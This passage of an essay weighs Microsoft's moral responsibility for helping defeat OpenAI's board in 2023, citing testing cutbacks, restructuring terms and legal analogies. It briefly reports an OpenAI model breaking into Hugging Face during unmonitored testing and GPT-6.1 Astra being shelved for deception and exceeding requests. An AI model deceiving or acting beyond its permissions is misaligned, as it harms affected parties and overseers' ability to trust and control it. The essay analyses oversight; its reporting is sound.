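Unlike a lock, however, a board has to decide to act. The old directors might have approved a rushed launch, or heard about it too late, as they did with ChatGPT. OpenAI still had a board after the crisis, and the new directors had the same legal powers, so critics have to show that they were less willing to use them. That is plausible, since any director who thinks of dismissing Altman again will remember what happened last time, but it is hard to prove.

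Time matters as well. If the family had come home, noticed the unlocked door and left it that way for a week, the decorator would have had a good answer to a claim about a theft on the seventh day.

### Whose choice was it?

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die out when a second man, who is not working with him, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people would say the second man caused the fire. When someone freely and knowingly brings about a harm, we do not usually look for an earlier cause.

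If Altman rushes a launch years after Microsoft's job offer, he is to blame, along with any directors who let him. If he does so because Google or Anthropic rushed one first, their leaders also made a free choice.

But the example fits OpenAI badly. The man with the petrol wanted the forest to burn, while executives who race usually hope that nobody will get hurt. A later person's carelessness is less likely than deliberate harm to break the causal link between the first person's act and the outcome. The two men were also strangers, whereas Altman was Microsoft's partner, and Microsoft promised to support him before it knew what the directors had found. A company that helps to put someone back in charge bears some responsibility for his later decisions, especially if they resemble the conduct that led to his dismissal.

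One person's guilt does not have to reduce another's. In *Stansbie v Troman*, the thief was fully to blame for stealing, but the decorator who had left the house unlocked still had to pay. Later choices at OpenAI therefore weaken Microsoft's link to a future harm without breaking it. The link gets weaker with each year in which other people have a fair chance to restore the check that Microsoft helped to remove.

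### The lost excuse

Companies that fund and supply a lab can usually say that restraining it is someone else's job. Before November 2023 this was a fairly good excuse for Microsoft. OpenAI had told its investors in writing that the mission came first, and Altman had told the Senate that the nonprofit's board was in charge.

Under contract law, a homeowner who must pay a builder once an inspector approves the work cannot keep the inspector out and then refuse to pay because the work wasn't approved. Similarly, Microsoft cannot help defeat OpenAI's board and then defend its support for a racing lab by pointing to the board's responsibilities.

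Microsoft could not restore the excuse by replying that the board was too weak to win anyway. If so, Microsoft had learned by the end of that week that it could not rely on the board to restrain anyone. If the board was strong enough to restrain OpenAI, Microsoft helped to defeat a working safeguard.

This argument holds even if the hiring offer was justified. A walker who breaks a clifftop fence to escape a fire has done nothing wrong, but once he is safe, he should not leave the gap for others to fall through and then blame whoever maintains the fence. Similarly, even if Microsoft was only protecting itself, it afterwards had more reason than an ordinary investor to care whether OpenAI had a working safety check.

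Under this argument, Microsoft loses an excuse, but that does not mean it has done harm, so the result is narrower than its critics may want. Microsoft would still have to do something that needed excusing, such as supplying more computing power to a lab that it knew was cutting corners. It could also regain the excuse if OpenAI acquired a reliable new check and Microsoft did not interfere with it, so what OpenAI did after 2023 matters too.

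### Signs of haste

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Lawfare reports that OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, and quotes Leike as saying that his researchers had been "struggling for compute".

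Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who described the Bing test in India, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024. He connected this to the board crisis, saying that the departure of three directors who focused on AGI safety had "sealed the deal" and that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been consolidating power since then.

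Kokotajlo also said that his worries began before the crisis, that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes, and that he could not speak for everyone who left. Leike's complaint covered earlier years too. The crisis probably sped up a change that had already started. The resignations show that many of the people who knew most about long-term safety had lost confidence in OpenAI, but they don't show that it released anything dangerous. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

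The reports about testing are closer to direct evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to assess new models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months to assess GPT-4, which was released under the old board. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing nearly finished models. Automation can save a lot of time, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because some testers thought the work had become less thorough.

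A few days later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a provision for the case where another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions. It must first:

1. confirm that the risks have really changed;
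2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
3. judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision. It is in tension with the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI, though the new provision is about careless rivals. The conditions would rule out a simple race to the bottom if OpenAI applied them honestly, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met them, and they have the most to lose if a rival gets ahead.

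### Signs of restraint

The crisis prompted OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, but Altman had already sent Microsoft a similar plan in 2022. The first public version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed it.

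In one respect, they obtained a better check than the old board had, because it included a way to halt a particular model. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission, not shareholders' potential gains. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) traces the committee's authority to a board decision of September 2024, so the new board had begun to rebuild the check a year before the restructuring.

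Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still described the result as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. This is a significant concession from campaigners who had tried to stop the restructuring.

Other critics doubted that anyone would use the powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Former employee Page Hedley pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the nonprofit and the company had the same directors, apart from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to dismiss themselves from the company's board for ignoring the nonprofit.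 OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

In early August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). One of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026), OpenAI responded by rewriting its Preparedness Framework and requiring a form of monitoring that increases the computing needed for a training run by about 20 per cent.

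On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level, and OpenAI launched it that month with stronger safeguards. By the end of the month, the company had paused training of its most advanced models and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) adds that Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

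A lab that cared only about speed would not have given up a flagship release. Still, most of these steps came after something had gone wrong. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed", with three GPT-6 models in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and the news reports do not credit that decision to the Safety and Security Committee.

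OpenAI's managers were therefore willing to hold back a model, but nobody outside management seems to have made them do it. That supports the view that later choices break the link between Microsoft's role in the crisis and a later race, since managers who are free to shelve a model are also free to release one. It does less to restore Microsoft's excuse, because a safety check has to work when the chief executive disagrees with it, and the public has not yet seen the committee overrule Altman.

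### Rivals, including Microsoft

Other labs sped up too. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies, and City AM also names Google, Meta and xAI among the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. The old board would have faced the same pressure if it had survived, and some of the haste after 2023 would have happened anyway. The change of board therefore can't be blamed for the whole difference between OpenAI's testing in 2023 and in 2025.

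Microsoft has since become a competitor itself. A revised agreement left it free to compete directly with OpenAI, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). In October 2026 it announced a base model, MAI-Base-2. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that the model outperforms the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing to train, according to a Business Insider report relayed in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026). A month later Microsoft released seven more models, described in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

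Suleyman has also called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, yet Abhijith M B (2026) observes in *Really, really nervous* that Microsoft has not slowed down. Microsoft did open a public consultation in September on how its models should behave (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026), but a code of conduct for models does not give anyone the power to stop their release.

Microsoft would be responsible for harm done by its own models because it developed them, regardless of what happened with OpenAI's board. Those models could also add to Microsoft's responsibility for haste at OpenAI, which now has to compete with its largest backer.

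### Launch pressure before the crisis

Microsoft put commercial pressure on OpenAI more directly in the two years before the crisis than it did with the job offer. That earlier pressure may be better evidence for the charge that Microsoft encouraged OpenAI to race.

In her deposition, Murati confirmed what her notes suggest about the $100 million revenue target of 2022. According to GeekWire, she said Altman had told her "it was important to achieve this goal to receive Microsoft's continued investments". With up to $10 billion of investment at stake, OpenAI had good reason to treat the target as an instruction.

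In mid-January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT launched, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that "getting this in place sooner is best". Two weeks later he asked how many people had subscribed. Altman told him that legal issues had delayed the paid version, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people because it could serve only 6 million a day. The paid version went on sale on 1 February for $20 a month.

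These messages tie Microsoft to OpenAI's decisions more closely than the job offer does. Nadella discussed the decision with Altman, who made it, and got roughly what he wanted. A critic who relies on the messages does not have to guess what a different board would have done years later. If OpenAI had released something dangerous after an exchange like this one, few people would accept that Altman's free choice cleared Nadella of blame for urging him to hurry.

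Nadella's request was fairly harmless, which weakens this evidence. ChatGPT was already available to the public, and charging for it did not make it more dangerous. Altman had invited Nadella's opinion, and his own reason for hurrying was that OpenAI had run out of capacity. Investors also ordinarily want revenue targets. The messages show a habit of pushing for speed, but not a push to skip a safety test. The Bing test in India would be a much more serious example if the New Yorker was right that Microsoft went ahead without approval, because Microsoft itself would have bypassed a safety review. Microsoft was also open about racing. When it launched its new Bing in February 2023, Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

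### A three per cent effect

How much slower would AI development have been if the old board had kept its power? Nobody knows, but invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Call the excess speed of the field the difference between how fast developers move and how fast they would move if none of them had rivals. Suppose that:

- there was a 20 per cent chance that the old board would at some point have acted against a rushed launch;
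- if it had acted, it would have had a 50 per cent chance of prevailing;
- if it had prevailed, OpenAI's restraint would have removed 30 per cent of the field's excess speed.

The expected effect is 20% × 50% × 30%, or 3 per cent. If racing brings a dangerous system forward by 20 months, the board would have delayed it by six months if it had acted and won, but the expected delay is only about 18 days. Microsoft's own contribution is the 3 per cent multiplied by the chance that its offer made the difference. If that chance was 50 per cent, its contribution was 1.5 per cent.

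Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption about the board and its rivals | Chance that the board acts | Chance that it prevails | Excess speed removed | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid board, rivals carry on regardless | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.3% |
| The example above | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Determined board, some rivals slow down too | 50% | 70% | 40% | 14% |

The true effect could be larger than calculated, because a chief executive who knows that his board might dismiss him may be more careful even if the board never acts. It could also be smaller, or even harmful, if a less careful lab took the lead while OpenAI waited.

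The effect of 3 per cent is an average. In nine cases out of ten the board would have changed nothing, and in the tenth it would have removed nearly a third of the excess speed. Even a small average effect can matter if the danger is large enough. Derek Parfit warned in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against ignoring small chances when an act could affect a very large number of people. Suppose that racing adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, and that this added danger is proportional to the excess speed. Racing then causes 10,000 deaths on average, and cutting the excess speed by 3 per cent would prevent 300 of them.

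The seriousness of a wrong does not depend only on its expected effect. Someone who disables the smoke alarm in a block of flats probably makes no difference that night, because a fire is unlikely, but the residents are still entitled to a working alarm. Likewise, if Microsoft broke a duty of good faith by helping to defeat the board, it did so in November 2023, whatever OpenAI released later.

The small effect limits how much Microsoft could be blamed for a later disaster. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury, which deprived him of a 25 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disability. The hospital admitted negligence, but the House of Lords refused to award damages for the disability because he would probably have suffered it anyway. In moral judgements we can give small chances more weight than English courts do, but,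 like the courts, we can distinguish a grave fault from responsibility for everything that follows. The 3 per cent estimates only how much difference the board would have made, and Microsoft's share of the blame also depends on what it knew and did.

### What changes a partner's share

A strategic partner can deserve much more of the blame if it knows more. Microsoft knew little in 2023 about why the directors had acted, but it now knows much more about OpenAI. Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had privately compared its new model with OpenAI's, which suggests that it has information other investors lack. The reports of shortened testing were public. If Microsoft learns that OpenAI is about to release a model that OpenAI's own testers think is unsafe, and helps to run it anyway, Microsoft will be hard to excuse.

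Microsoft's control over OpenAI, by contrast, has weakened. OpenAI's finance chief wrote in early 2026 that the company had relied on a single computing provider three years earlier and now used several, and OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon just after the restructuring. Microsoft can no longer halt OpenAI by itself, so it bears less responsibility for failing to slow OpenAI down. It still benefits heavily, with a stake of about 27 per cent after the restructuring and a commitment from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. That benefit makes it fairer to expect Microsoft to spend money and effort on preventing harm, though it does not by itself make Microsoft guilty.

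A partner can also reduce its share of the blame by helping to rebuild oversight. Microsoft had an excellent opportunity to do this in 2025, because OpenAI could not restructure without its approval. According to GeekWire, the companies bargained over Microsoft's stake, cloud contracts and rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft secured those rights until 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI, and only an independent panel can now declare that it has. This removed the one direct hold the old board had over Microsoft. The attorneys general, not Microsoft, are publicly credited with the safety committee's powers.

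Microsoft could still promise to keep supplying OpenAI with computing on the same terms, whoever the board chooses as chief executive, and to tell the directors before offering a dismissed executive any help. It could also agree not to offer jobs to the whole staff while the board and management are in dispute over safety, if its lawyers could draft the promise narrowly enough to satisfy competition law. Directors who wanted to stop a launch would then know that their largest supplier would not make it impossible to stick to that decision.
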